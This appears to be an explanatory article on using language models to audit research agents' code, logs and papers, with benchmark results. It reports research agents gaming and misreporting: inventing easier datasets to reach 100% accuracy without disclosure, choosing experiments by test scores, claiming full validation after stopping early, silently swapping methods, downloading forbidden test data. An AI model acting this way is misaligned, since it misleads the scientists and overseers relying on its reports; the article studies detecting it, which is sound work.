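# Language models as auditors of AI-generated research code and experiment logs

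## What does a model auditor of research code and logs do?

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. With tools such as a terminal and a file system, it can also write a program, run it, read the output and choose the next step. A *research agent* is a language model that uses such tools to do science. It writes the experiment code, runs it and reports the results, often as a finished paper. An *auditor* is a language model, with or without tools, that checks a research agent's work for errors. A person who does this is called a human reviewer.

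A model auditor checks the code and experiment records behind a paper to see whether the work happened as described. A peer reviewer, by contrast, mostly reads the paper and judges whether the idea is new and the argument convincing. Most auditing so far concerns machine learning research, where the experiment is itself a computer program. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) covers only that field because outsiders can inspect the material there.

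The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues released in 2024, was one of the first systems to go from an idea to a manuscript without human intervention, though it relied on code templates that people had prepared. Its successor didn't use templates, and by mid-2025 several workshops and one major conference had accepted papers from such systems, with varying amounts of human help. In September 2025, *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) presented what appears to be the first auditor of these systems' logs and code with a published score. Agents4Science, an online conference with AI systems as first authors, was held on 22 October 2025. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that it received 315 submissions and accepted 48. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audited submitted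 code, and the conference's *Paper Submissions* page has a column for the results.

Audits came into use in ordinary publishing in 2026. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) used an agent to audit 36 accepted papers, containing 133 tables and figures, at the conference STAI-X 2026. Human reviewers approved 20 of the issues the agent raised, and a paper with an unresolved issue could not enter the proceedings. There were related efforts the same year at MLSys and ICML, two larger machine learning conferences.

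### What a research agent leaves behind

In a hypothetical project, a biologist asks a research agent whether a small neural network identifies birds from their song more accurately when it is also given the time of day. By the next morning, the agent has produced a six-page paper reporting that adding the time of day raises accuracy from 88.0% to 91.4%, averaged over five training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

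The agent has also left a folder of *artifacts*, meaning everything besides the paper. The code repository holds three programs. `prepare_data.py` cuts long recordings into clips and splits them into a training set and a test set, `train.py` trains the network, and `evaluate.py` scores it on the test set. A configuration file holds the settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network. Each run has a *log* of the program's output, and a results file collects the final scores. The artifacts also include the *trajectory*, a step-by-step record of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. It is often the only record of failed runs and abandoned settings.

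A patient reviewer could get through the bird project in a day or two, but real projects can be much larger. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers in 417 hours, a little over 17 days, at about $1,120 a paper. It used about 130 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per paper. Much of that is probably the same text, reread by the model at each step, so the record itself is smaller, but it was still too much for the available reviewers. The developers selected 88 volunteers and gave them the code, logs and raw output. In about three weeks, 55 of them wrote 282 valid reviews, and 26 papers got none.

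A single project can be just as hard to review. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent that works in rounds, with a scientist choosing the direction between them. One astronomy project ran to 16 rounds and 190 model configurations. According to the paper, a scientist would have to read tens of thousands of lines of generated code before every decision, or millions of lines including the logs.

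### The errors an auditor looks for

Auditors are more useful for finding *silent errors* than crashes, which are easy to notice. A silent error lets the code run to the end but produces a plausible, wrong result. Published lists classify these errors differently. Luo and colleagues test for four pitfalls, while Tang and colleagues gave their reviewers a list of eight failure modes, including invented references and bad prose. Five classes cover most silent errors in code and logs.

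Data mishandling comes earliest in a project. The best-known form is *data leakage*, in which information from the test data reaches training or model selection. In the bird project, `prepare_data.py` shuffles the clips before dividing them, so clips from one recording land in both sets and the network can recognise the background hiss instead of the bird. Agents also swap the data. Luo and colleagues secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so an honest run should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of twenty runs. It had cut down the dataset or made up an easier one, rather than looking at the test labels, and its papers did not always disclose this.

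Wrong implementation means that the code does something different from the method the paper describes. The project set out to measure how much knowing the time of day helps the network, but a misspelt column name in `train.py` fills that input with zeros, so the network never receives it.

An evaluation is wrong when the score does not measure what readers will think it measures, even if the method is fine. The bird project's `evaluate.py`, for example, leaves out clips shorter than two seconds, which are the hard ones. Trivial details, such as the order in which measures are listed, can also affect which ones a system reports. Luo and colleagues offered a system called Agent Laboratory two equally valid accuracy measures. With one order of listing, it reported only the first in all 20 runs. With the order reversed, it reported both in 17 of 20.

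Selective reporting is harder to see because every number in the paper may be real. One form is using test scores to choose which experiment to report, after which those scores are no longer independent measurements. Luo and colleagues tested for this by taking sets of five finished experiments, ranked from best to worst, and reversing only their test scores. A system that selected on training and validation results, as it should, would have kept its choice. The AI Scientist v2 never picked the lowest-ranked experiment before the reversal, but picked it in 49% of 200 trials afterwards.

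The last class covers reports that do not match the runs. *Fabrication* is the usual word for a reported result or method that the code, data or logs contradict, and it does not imply intent. Outright invention seems to be less common than misattribution. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of nine research agents, found that unsupported numbers were mostly real values attached to the wrong experiment, metric or run. For example, the bird paper's 91.4% is the best run's score presented as the average of five runs, so it is also a case of selective reporting.

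### Three designs

The simplest auditor is a single prompt. Luo and colleagues wrote one for each of their four pitfalls and filled it with the task description, the paper, the code, the logs and a short list of rules. For data leakage, the model has to check whether training or tuning touched the test data, and whether the agent used that data only once, after training was over. The model answers yes or no and cites evidence. Small mistakes in such a prompt can matter, and the printed version for selective reporting ends with a question about data leakage, apparently because of a copying error. The rules in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) are more mechanical. They require the model to confirm that every function named in a report exists, that parameter values match the code, and that experimental values agree with the raw result files. A single prompt is cheap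 to run and easy to repeat, but the artifacts have to fit into it, and whoever assembles it decides what the model sees.

An agent, by contrast, chooses which files to read. The Claude Code audits at Agents4Science worked this way, and their findings include file names, line numbers and often a suggested fix. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 lists the files examined, the longest of which has 1,490 lines, and marks three others as not read in detail. Because an agent chooses what to read, it can miss the file that matters most. It can also be confidently wrong, as when the same audit mistook the names of real OpenAI models for invented ones.

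Some agents do a *static audit*, which means they read the code without running it. In a *dynamic audit*, the agent runs the code and compares its output with the results the paper reports. Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 213, a project on investment in office buildings, shows what a static audit can miss. The auditor noticed that the evaluation code used only the last layer of a neural network, skipping the two hidden layers before it, and concluded that the reported results rested on wrong values. But by the audit's own figures, the last layer takes 64 numbers and the code supplies 14, so that line should crash instead of producing wrong values. The auditor had found a real defect but misjudged its effect, and running the code once would have revealed the mistake.

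Dong and colleagues illustrate the dynamic version with a made-up example. An author declares that a script reproduces a table of errors to within 0.001. The agent runs the script and gets 0.64 and 0.36 where the paper has 0.80 and 0.60. The new values are the squares of the old ones, so the script is evidently missing a square root. A human reviewer approves the issue, and the author corrects the code.

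Agents can also search a project's history. Queen and colleagues attach their agents to saved checkpoints of the whole project. In one case, an audit traced a forbidden download of test data to the round in which it happened. The team returned to the checkpoint before that round and reran the later work under tighter restrictions.

The remaining design runs *deterministic checks* before the model. These are fixed programs that each test one stated condition and always give the same answer for the same input. In *ScientistOne* (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026), a Google research agent tags each factual claim in its draft with a source, such as a line in a log or an entry in a score file. Fixed checks confirm that the source exists and that the reported score matches the recorded one. A model then looks for overclaiming, internal contradictions and unfair comparisons, which no fixed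 rule can catch. For finished papers from any system, Meng and colleagues rerun the submitted solution to verify the score, look up references in scholarly databases, and use a majority vote over several model readings to judge whether the code matches the described method. *Beyond the Text* (2026) also works in stages. It links each claim to the code that should support it, then runs that code to collect evidence.

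How reliable a fixed check is depends on the condition it tests. *Beyond fabrication* found that checking only whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's files accepts almost all misattributed numbers, since they do appear there. A stricter check, which traces a number to the particular result it is supposed to describe, was right about most of the claims it certified. But most of the claims it could not certify were traceable too, so a failed check is a reason to look further, not proof of an error.

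### One audit from start to finish

Suppose an auditor of the mixed design, with permission to run code, receives the bird project's paper and its whole folder of artifacts. A simple search finds 91.4 in the results file and passes it. A stricter check recomputes the average of the five runs (91.4, 86.9, 87.5, 87.1 and 86.8) and gets 87.9, slightly below the 88.0 of the network without the time of day, so the improvement disappears.

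Next the model reads, starting with the raw logs and data outputs. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), an account of four attempts at autonomous research, advises evaluators to work from these because models tend to mistake errors for signal and to be too optimistic about middling results. An agent's own summary reflects that optimism. In the bird project, the auditor finds a warning in the raw training logs that a column is missing and has been replaced with zeros. It then opens `prepare_data.py`, suspects leakage, changes the split so that no recording appears in both the training and test sets, and trains again. Accuracy falls to 79%, with or without the time of day as an input.

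The output is a list of *flags*, each a statement that something is wrong, with a grade and the evidence:

| Grade | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High | 91.4% is the best of five runs; the average is 87.9% | Results file and five logs |
| High | The network never received the time of day | Warning in the logs; column name in `train.py` |
| High | Clips from one recording are in both training and test sets | `prepare_data.py`; rerun with a corrected division |
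| Low | Learning rate is 0.001 in the paper but 0.01 in the configuration file | Paper; configuration file |

Agents4Science also graded submissions as a whole. Submission 213 got a HIGH grade for its broken evaluation and missing outputs. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2024) gave submission 197 a medium grade. The code looked functional, but checking it required paid access to a proprietary model and data that the submission did not include. The report's date must be the auditor's mistake.

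A human reviewer checks the four flags on the bird project and confirms the first three. The fourth is wrong because the trajectory contains the command that started the training, and that command replaced the 0.01 with 0.001. The reviewer also notices that `evaluate.py` leaves out short clips, which the auditor missed.

### How to score an auditor

Scoring requires a *ground truth*, a list of the real errors to compare the flags against. Researchers get one either by having people examine the work or by inserting errors themselves, called *planted errors*. Luo and colleagues labelled projects by hand and, where a pitfall was rare, altered the code and logs to create it.

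*Recall* is the share of real errors that the auditor flags, and *precision* is the share of its flags that are right. The bird audit found three of four errors with four flags, so both are 75%. Many studies count whole projects instead of single errors, which also makes it possible to measure the *false-alarm rate*, the share of sound items that the auditor flags. Here are invented counts for 100 projects:

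| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed projects | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Sound projects | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Recall is 32 out of 40, or 80%. Precision is 32 out of 44, about 73%, and the false-alarm rate is 12 out of 60, or 20%. *F1* combines the first two into their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.76

Luo and colleagues report an F1 of 0.75 for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with access to logs and code. Half the projects in their test set are flawed, so an auditor that flagged every project without reading any of them would have a recall of 100%, a precision of 50% and an F1 of 0.67.

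Precision also depends on how common errors are. If the auditor in the table checked 100 new projects, of which only 10 were flawed, with the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would flag 8 of the flawed projects and 18 of the 90 sound ones. Its precision would drop from 73% to 31%. Real error rates are uncertain, but they may not be near one half. Volunteers who read the FARS papers raised integrity problems in 39 of the 140 they reviewed. A balanced test can therefore overstate an auditor's precision on research that is mostly sound.

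## How many of the flaws that people find do model auditors find?

Across studies, model auditors found from under half to a little over four fifths of the flaws that people had identified. Newer models do better, but the results also depend on the question the auditor has to answer and on how researchers compiled the list of flaws.

### Four yes-or-no questions

Luo and colleagues tested their single-prompt auditor on projects from Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, using 200 projects for each of the four pitfalls. They had to plant some pitfalls, including data leakage and the misuse of accuracy measures. For leakage, they changed the code so that the training set included the test set, then edited the logs to match. The auditor, a May 2025 preview of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project once without the logs and code and once with them.

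| Pitfall | Recall, paper only | False-alarm rate, paper only | Recall, with logs and code | False-alarm rate, with logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy test datasets | 67% | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 47% | 56% | 83% | 22% |
| Misuse of accuracy measures | 42% | 44% | 76% | 29% |
| Selective reporting | 32% | 25% | 67% | 27% |
| All four | 47% | 44% | 78% | 30% |

Given only the paper, the auditor classified 51% of projects correctly, with an F1 of 0.48. Half the projects were flawed, so random guessing would have done about as well. With the logs and code, accuracy rose to 74% and F1 to 0.75.

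The 51% is a useful baseline for anyone who reviews AI-generated research by reading only the paper, but it partly reflects how Luo and colleagues built the test. They planted leakage in the code and logs, and they don't mention changing the paper. If the paper stayed the same, no reader could have found the error in it. The auditor did slightly better than chance, at 57.5%, on the choice of datasets, which a paper normally names. The experiment also added the logs and code together, so we can't tell which helped more.

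Even with everything available, the auditor missed a third of the cases of selective reporting. To catch one, it has to compare the paper with all the runs in the logs and find those the paper omits. It missed only 13% of the poor dataset choices, but it also flagged 42% of the projects with sound choices. Whether a dataset is too easy is a matter of judgement, and the prompt included an instruction to look for easy ones.

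Luo and colleagues collected the auditor's explanations but scored only its yes-or-no answers, so a correct yes counted even if the reason was wrong. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) measured how often the reason is wrong in a different kind of code, which describes computer chips. Twelve models judged 114 faulty chip modules. They correctly answered "buggy" 1,309 times and named the real defect in 94% of those cases. The weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, called 74% of the faulty modules buggy but correctly explained only 41% of them.

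### Where papers and code disagree

*SCICOQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026) gave 22 models a paper and its code and asked them to list the places where the two disagree. This task is more open-ended than a yes-or-no question, where the auditor already knows what to look for. The language-processing conference ACL accepted the benchmark in 2026. It uses papers by human researchers and has no logs, so it covers only part of an auditor's job.

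The real discrepancies came from GitHub issues, which are public problem reports that users file on the code-hosting site, and from 171 reports by researchers who had tried to reproduce a published paper. Models picked out candidates from 10,636 issues and the reproduction reports, and people filtered these down to 124. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 then checked each candidate against the paper and the code, and a person settled their disagreements, which left 92 discrepancies in 72 papers. In one example on UKP Lab's project page, *SciCoQA*, the paper describes a penalty on negative values of a quantity, but the code penalises positive values.

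Nearly all of these papers are from computer science, because other fields rarely publish such reports. Xu, Zhu and colleagues built a separate benchmark for bioinformatics software in *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026). To cover more fields and get more cases, Baumgärtner and Gurevych had GPT-5 create 543 synthetic discrepancies by making small changes to 204 code repositories, usually to a few lines in one file. A smaller model, GPT-OSS 20B, judged whether each reported mismatch matched a known discrepancy. Its judgements agreed well with human ones (F1 of 87.5%).

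| Model | Recall, 92 real discrepancies | Recall, 543 synthetic discrepancies |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 46.7% | 64.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| GPT-5 | 41.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 41.3% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.1% | 48.4% |

The best model on the real set found 43 of the 92 discrepancies, or 46.7%. All six models found a larger share of the synthetic ones. GPT-5 wrote the synthetic discrepancies, which may explain why its gap is the widest, at almost 29 points, but can't explain the gap of nine or ten points for the two Gemini models. The synthetic set also has a different mix of discrepancy types and includes smaller repositories from other sciences, but neither difference seems to account for the whole gap. On synthetic computer science papers alone, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.9%, still eight points above its score on the real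 set. Adjusting its synthetic score to match the real set's mix of types lowers it by only about three points. Planted discrepancies are probably easier to spot. The models rank in nearly the same order on both sets, with a correlation of 0.94, so the synthetic set is more useful for comparing models than for estimating how much any of them would miss.

Details that the paper omits were the hardest to find. Across both sets, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 63% of the steps that the paper describes and the code lacks, 56% of the contradictions, and only 42% of the important steps that are in the code but not in the paper. An auditor can check the code for each step that the paper describes, but code also contains many details that no paper would mention, and the auditor has to decide which of them matter. The bird project has an omission of this kind, because its `evaluate.py` silently drops short clips.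 Half of the discrepancies from the reproduction reports were omissions, which made that source harder than GitHub. The two best models found 36% of the discrepancies from the reports and 59.5% of those from GitHub.

Recall also fell as the input grew. GPT-5 found 77.5% of discrepancies when all the relevant code was in the first 32,000 tokens of the prompt, but 50.7% when some of it came after the first 131,000. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 64.4% to 37.3%. The prompts nearly always fitted within both models' limits, so the models missed discrepancies even when they had received all the relevant code. Larger projects may also contain subtler discrepancies, which could explain part of the drop.

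The models may have relied on memorized papers to find some of the discrepancies. When Baumgärtner and Gurevych supplied only the code, the average recall of the eight best models on the real set fell from 39.9% to 20.8%, so they still found about half as many discrepancies as with the paper. Comments and documentation in the code explain some of that, but many of the papers were probably also in the training data. Most models did worst on papers from 2025, which were largely too recent to be included. A research agent's paper is always new to its auditor, so the overall scores may overstate how well models would audit one.

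Baumgärtner and Gurevych left out routine engineering details, default settings that a user can change to match the paper, and bugs unrelated to the paper's description of the method. The benchmark therefore measures whether the code matches the paper, not whether the code is correct. If the bird paper had reported shuffling the clips before dividing them, the code would match it exactly, but the leakage would still inflate the result.

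### Newer models and auditors with tools

In *Dude* (September 2026), Liu, Zhao and colleagues published results for newer models on the same 92 real discrepancies. A single agent found 58.7% of them with GPT-5.4 and 64.1% with GPT-5.5.

Liu and colleagues' own system, Dude, divides the work among several agents. Some start from the paper, list its claims and search the code for each one. Others start from the code, list its notable choices and look for them in the paper, which helps find omissions. With GPT-5.4, this division alone raised recall to 75.0%, but precision fell from 91.5% to 74.2% because the agents read vague sentences in the paper as specific promises and reported trivial details of the code. Liu and colleagues then added a negotiation step, in which one agent corrects such readings against the paper and another rechecks the code. They also added a filter to remove details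 with little bearing on the paper's contribution. The full system reached 80.4% recall and 93.7% precision with the same model, and 82.6% recall with GPT-5.5. Compared with a single agent, it improved most on omissions from the paper, by an average of 28.5 points across four models.

Part of the rise from 46.7% to 82.6% may come from differences in how the tests were run. Liu and colleagues used a different model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to match flags with the list. Their agents could also open files one at a time and search the web, where the GitHub issues and reproduction reports that the answers came from are public. But several agents also did better than one on 20 recent conference papers with no existing list of errors. With GPT-5.4, a single agent found 52.7% of the 55 confirmed discrepancies in these papers, and Dude found 81.8%. The 55 came from flags raised by the methods under test, so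 the figures are better for comparing those methods than for estimating how many discrepancies all of them missed.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to auditing a research agent's whole record. Eight agent systems each attempted 100 research tasks from seven sciences, producing 800 trajectories. Three experts read 50 of these and marked which of 45 kinds of failure each contained, such as describing a method that the code never implements. Claude Opus 5, given only the transcript in a single call, found 63.5% of the failures the experts had marked, with 70.2% precision. An agent that could run code and open the original code, logs, data and report found 80.7%, with 85.4% precision.

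Access to the files probably explains only part of that improvement. The agent also followed a fixed list of stages to inspect, had to cite evidence such as a line in a log, and had to redo any analysis that failed an automatic quality check. The 80.7% is also easier to reach than it sounds, because the score counts kinds of failure in each trajectory, so finding one of three unsupported claims could be enough. The research agents also often wrote down the flaw themselves. By the auditor's count, 82.5% of the 800 trajectories contained a critical problem that the research agent had identified in its own review before reporting its conclusion unchanged. An auditor can find such a flaw by reading the agent's notes carefully, with little independent investigation.

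### How the list of errors shapes recall

All these scores depend on the ground truth, and each way of building one distorts recall differently.

SciCoQA's real set starts from reported issues, which have the advantage that somebody found them while working with the code. But people report the problems they run into, and a person who has fixed one has little reason to look for the rest. The list is therefore short, at 1.3 discrepancies per paper, and probably over-represents errors with visible effects. Models selected the candidates and then had to confirm them, which probably removed some errors too subtle for a model to recognise even when given a description. That would make the measured recall too high.

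Hand labels can cover a whole project, but experts disagree about what counts as an error. In a pilot for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people marked the errors in 50 failed agent trajectories, step by step. Their agreement was 0.538 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers counted a step as wrong only if all three people had marked it. This rule keeps the obvious errors and drops the disputed ones, so it tends to raise recall. It also treats a correct flag as a false alarm if only two of the three people noticed the error. Fei and colleagues' experts reached a kappa of 0.85, but only after five rounds of refining the categories until they agreed.

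Labelling by hand also takes a lot of time. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), seven experts each spent more than 300 hours on agent trajectories, even though a model proposed the labels.

Having people confirm what a model has flagged introduces its own bias. For *Failure as a Process* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for a large collection of coding-agent trajectories, and two people read each failed trajectory and settled the final labels. They agreed closely, with kappas from 0.78 to 0.94, but they had started from the same draft. People are more likely to correct a wrong label than to notice a missing one, so an auditor from the same model family as the drafter may score well partly because it misses the same flaws. If people check only the flags, they can measure the auditor's precision but not how many flaws it missed. This was the case in the audit of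 36 papers at STAI-X 2026, where reviewers looked only at the flags and approved 20 issues.

Planted errors avoid most of these problems, because the experimenter knows exactly where each one is. Scoring can be automatic. Queen and colleagues number the claims in a paper, corrupt some of them and compare the auditor's answers with the list, so no model has to judge whether two descriptions match. But planted errors tend to be easier to find. Mahmud had a real bug and a planted one for each of 42 chip designs. Across twelve models, reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs and 9 of 504 planted ones. The real bugs were mostly failed attempts by a language model to write the code, much like a research agent's mistakes. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes a single visible symbol, while a model's own bug is surrounded by code that looks right. Luo and colleagues' auditor was also slightly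 more accurate on the two pitfalls they identify as planted (80% and 73.5%) than on the other two (72.5% and 70%), but that difference could equally come from the pitfalls themselves.

A second weakness of planting is that the supposedly sound items may contain errors of their own, and a correct flag on such an item counts as a false alarm. Zhaohe Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, read every flag that the auditing system CrossAudit had raised on supposedly clean reports and datasets, and found that some pointed to real defects in how they were built for the study.

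Hidden tests are programs that check the output of code and that the auditor never sees. They need no human judgement at scoring time, and they give some of the lowest recall figures. Dong used them on short, general-purpose programs that had passed a visible set of tests and then failed a hidden one. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 10.7% of the 110 defective programs in a single reading. Over eight readings it flagged 30.0% of them at least once, along with 16.0% of the correct programs. GPT-6 Astra reached 32.7% in four readings. The task was hard because the visible tests had already removed the easy defects. Three families of auditors also all missed the same 57 defects, and two models that reviewed those cases judged that in 44 of them the written specification did not settle what the program should do, so the auditor could not know which answer the test expected.

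On scientific programming problems with tests written by scientists, GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72.8% of the defective programs and 36.0% of the correct ones over eight readings. Some of these labels are doubtful too, because an independent review of the problems found contradictory instructions and tests so strict that they reject correct answers. A few bad tests can have a large effect. In Mahmud's original set of 120 chip designs, six "buggy" modules worked correctly and failed only because of quirks in the simulator, and they accounted for half of all the bugs that the models appeared to miss.

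A list of errors that people or models noticed leaves out the errors that nobody found. To get a rough idea of how many their list had missed, Baumgärtner and Gurevych chose 20 papers in their own areas of expertise and checked 224 possible discrepancies that three models had flagged and that weren't on the list. They confirmed 177, 26 of them minor. After merging duplicates, dropping the minor cases and adding the discrepancies they already knew about, they had 129 for the 20 papers, or more than six per paper. Against this longer list, recall was 51% for GPT-5, 41% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 56% for GPT-OSS 20B.

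Even those figures are probably too high, because the list includes only discrepancies that a person had already reported or that at least one of the three models found. Of the 177 confirmed flags, 76 described a discrepancy that neither of the other two models raised. Because the models' findings overlapped so little, a fourth model would probably have found more discrepancies, and each would have lowered the recall of the first three.

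## Which silent errors can a model see in experiment code?

Silent errors get through because a computer stops a program when an instruction is impossible, such as multiplying two matrices whose sizes don't match, but not when an instruction can run and is scientifically wrong. Programmers can often test ordinary software against known answers, but researchers run an experiment because they don't know the answer. The correct output of a deep learning program is unknown, as Gwardys points out in *torchtest2* (2026). If a bird classifier scores 88%, it may be working properly, or a bug may be lowering its score.

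Here is a common example of data leakage, in which the code rescales the measurements before dividing them into training and test sets:

```python
X = StandardScaler().fit_transform(X)      # uses every clip
X_train, X_test, y_train, y_test = train_test_split(X, y)
```

The scaler subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Because it computes both from all the clips, the scaled training data carries some information about the test clips. The fix is to split first, fit the scaler on only the training clips, and use those means and standard deviations to scale the test clips. With thousands of clips, the mistake will barely change the score, but it can inflate the score a lot in a small dataset or in a step that also uses the labels, such as picking the measurements that best predict the species.

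The next example computes the accuracy of a network that listens for a rare owl in 1,000 test clips:

```python
pred = model(x_test) > 0.5                  # shape (1000, 1)
accuracy = (pred == y_test).float().mean()  # y_test has shape (1000,)
```

The predictions form a column and the labels a flat list, so PyTorch, the library that runs this code, compares every prediction with every label, making a million comparisons instead of a thousand. If the owl is in 10% of the clips, a perfect network scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, while a network that never reports an owl scores 90%. Both scores look plausible, but they rank the two networks in the wrong order.

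What an auditor can find depends largely on where the evidence lies:

| Where the evidence lies | Example | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| One line, or a few neighbouring lines | The code fits a scaler before the split | Read the code closely |
| Several files | The plan calls for a pretrained network, but the code trains one from scratch | Compare the plan, code and logs |
| The data | Some rows are in ångströms and the rest in picometres | Inspect the values or compute statistics over them |
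| Numerical behaviour | The prediction for one image changes with the other images in the batch | Run the code and measure |

The boundaries are not strict. The accuracy bug is in one line, but without the comments a reader couldn't tell that the line is wrong, because another file may set the shape of `y_test`.

### Errors in a few lines

*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that checks scientific Python code for 66 known mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped develop a separate question for each mistake. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model running on a single workstation graphics card, then answers each question yes or no for every file. For the question about scaler leakage, the model has to look for a scaler fitted on the full data before the split. The question also lists exceptions, including code with a comment stating that the step is intentional. That exception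 is risky when a research agent wrote the code, because the agent also writes the comments and can call a mistake intentional.

The results depended heavily on the test:

| Test material | Source of the correct answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short files written for each question | Known in advance | 97.7% accuracy |
| 50 generated scripts with 148 planted errors | Planted errors, matched by Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58% precision, 85% recall |
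| Notebooks from the data science site Kaggle, scaler-type leakage only | Human labels | 65% precision, 100% recall |
| Code from 38 published papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62% precision |
| Code from a later sample of 35 papers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 54% precision |

Part of the drop from 97.7% comes from comparing accuracy with precision. Each question's test files include at least three with the mistake and three without it, whereas in real code the mistake is nearly always absent. With 66 questions for each of 119 files, the first set of papers produced 7,854 answers. The judge confirmed 85 of the 137 flags. The other 52, which were wrong or doubtful, made up only 0.7% of the answers but more than a third of the flags. A tool that rarely raises false flags can therefore still waste much of a reviewer's time.

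Samsonau attributes the gap to differences between the code in real projects and the test files. Real projects use their own functions and library-specific idioms, while the test files are short and tidy. A code fragment also may not show where its data came from, and restricting the test to files with a whole pipeline removed many false flags.

The wording of the questions mattered too. For one question, the tool initially flagged all code that used a graphics card as hard to reproduce, until Claude Code narrowed the question to code that trains a model. Over three rounds of such changes, precision on the 38 papers rose from 20% to 62%. False flags fell from 408 to 45, but confirmed ones also fell by about a quarter, from 116 to 85. Because these papers guided the rewording, the 54% precision on the later sample is a better estimate for new code. In a study of scientific code, Dong found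 that results were similarly sensitive to how the task was worded.

Precision was lowest for the most serious errors. The judge confirmed only 5 of the 21 errors that the tool had flagged as critical, such as data leakage. It confirmed about 70% of the less serious ones, but some, such as slow loops and a missing setting that stops a saved model from loading on a computer without a graphics card, would not make a published result false.

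Recall on the Kaggle notebooks varied just as much between types of leakage. The tool found every case of the scaler type, but only 18% of the cases of repeated test-set use and none of the overlaps between training and test sets. It did catch one overlap in a published forecasting project that cut a single time series into overlapping windows before splitting them. A larger model may do better, since Luo and colleagues' auditor found most of the planted leakage, though the leakage they planted was crude.

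A deterministic check may be the better choice for leakage that follows a simple rule. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (2026) describes one that Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban published in 2024. Their program labels each piece of data as train, test, full or unknown, follows the labels through the code, and raises an error if test data reaches a step that fits a model. It achieved 93% precision on 2,111 Kaggle notebooks. But Samsonau estimates that existing tools cover only 9% to 14% of the 66 mistakes.

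### Departures from the plan

scicode-lint reads one file at a time, so it can't catch an error that shows up only when someone compares files. A line that sets the number of training passes to 5 isn't wrong in itself. It becomes wrong if the plan promised 50 and the paper reports 50.

*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied such departures in 30 attempts to reproduce known research across 12 areas of machine learning. Its system, ABE-Ralph, both directs and audits the research agent. Before the agent writes code, ABE-Ralph turns the reference paper into a contract, a structured file that lists the method's essential parts, the dataset, the training settings, the rival methods and the measures of success.

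After the run, a reproduction must pass three checks. The numerical check tests whether the difference between the method and its rival has the same direction as in the paper, and whether the method's score falls within a set tolerance. The structural check maps which functions call which and compares the map with the reference method's. The semantic check compares the code and logs with the contract to find shortcuts, such as a result typed directly into the code.

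In 17 of the 30 runs, Yu and colleagues found at least one problem, and many runs had several:

| Problem | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped early but claimed full validation | 16 | It tested one of three required configurations |
| It changed the protocol without reporting it | 6 | A download failed, so it trained a text summariser from scratch instead of starting from the pretrained version |
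| It replaced the core of the method | 5 | A text generator failed to compile, so it looked up exact matches instead |
| It ran the experiment at too small a scale | 4 | A simple network beat the more elaborate one that the paper favoured |
| It saved correct results under the wrong names | 2 | A fixed check could not find the scores |

The text-lookup case is especially hard to catch from results alone, because the substitute reached the expected scores without any training. Many of the other departures began with a practical obstacle. For instance, when a graphics card runs out of memory, an agent may shrink the images from 256 to 64 pixels a side, which lets the program run but changes the experiment. ABE-Ralph's contract allows the agent to process fewer images at a time but not to change their size.

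These counts don't show how many departures the checks missed, because a run counted as clean if it passed the same three checks. Yu and colleagues removed the checks one at a time to see what each contributed. The average quality score of the reproductions, 44.2 with all three checks, fell by 0.7 points without the numerical check, 1.6 without the structural check and 5.5 without the semantic check. This suggests that comparing the meaning of the plan and the code matters most, although the score doesn't measure the share of departures caught.

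The approach also needs a reference to compare against. An original project has no earlier paper to use as one, so its auditor would need a plan that the research agent wrote before the experiments began. Otherwise the agent can shorten the training and describe the shorter version as the design, and the auditor will have no mismatch to find.

### Errors in the data

Correct code can still produce a wrong result from faulty data. To measure how well a model notices such faults, Dong drew 280 samples of 120 rows from four public tables in the physical sciences, on concrete, aircraft wing noise, power plants and superconductors. Each sample came with a card explaining the columns and their units. Dong planted a fault in half of the samples, covering seven types of fault with 20 samples each.

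GPT-5.6 Terra read every table four times. For comparison, Dong wrote a validator that ran deterministic checks based only on the cards, and froze it before building any of the tables. The validator checked for values outside a stated range, negative values where none should occur, duplicated rows, the number −999 (a common code for a missing value), and whole numbers in a column that should have decimals.

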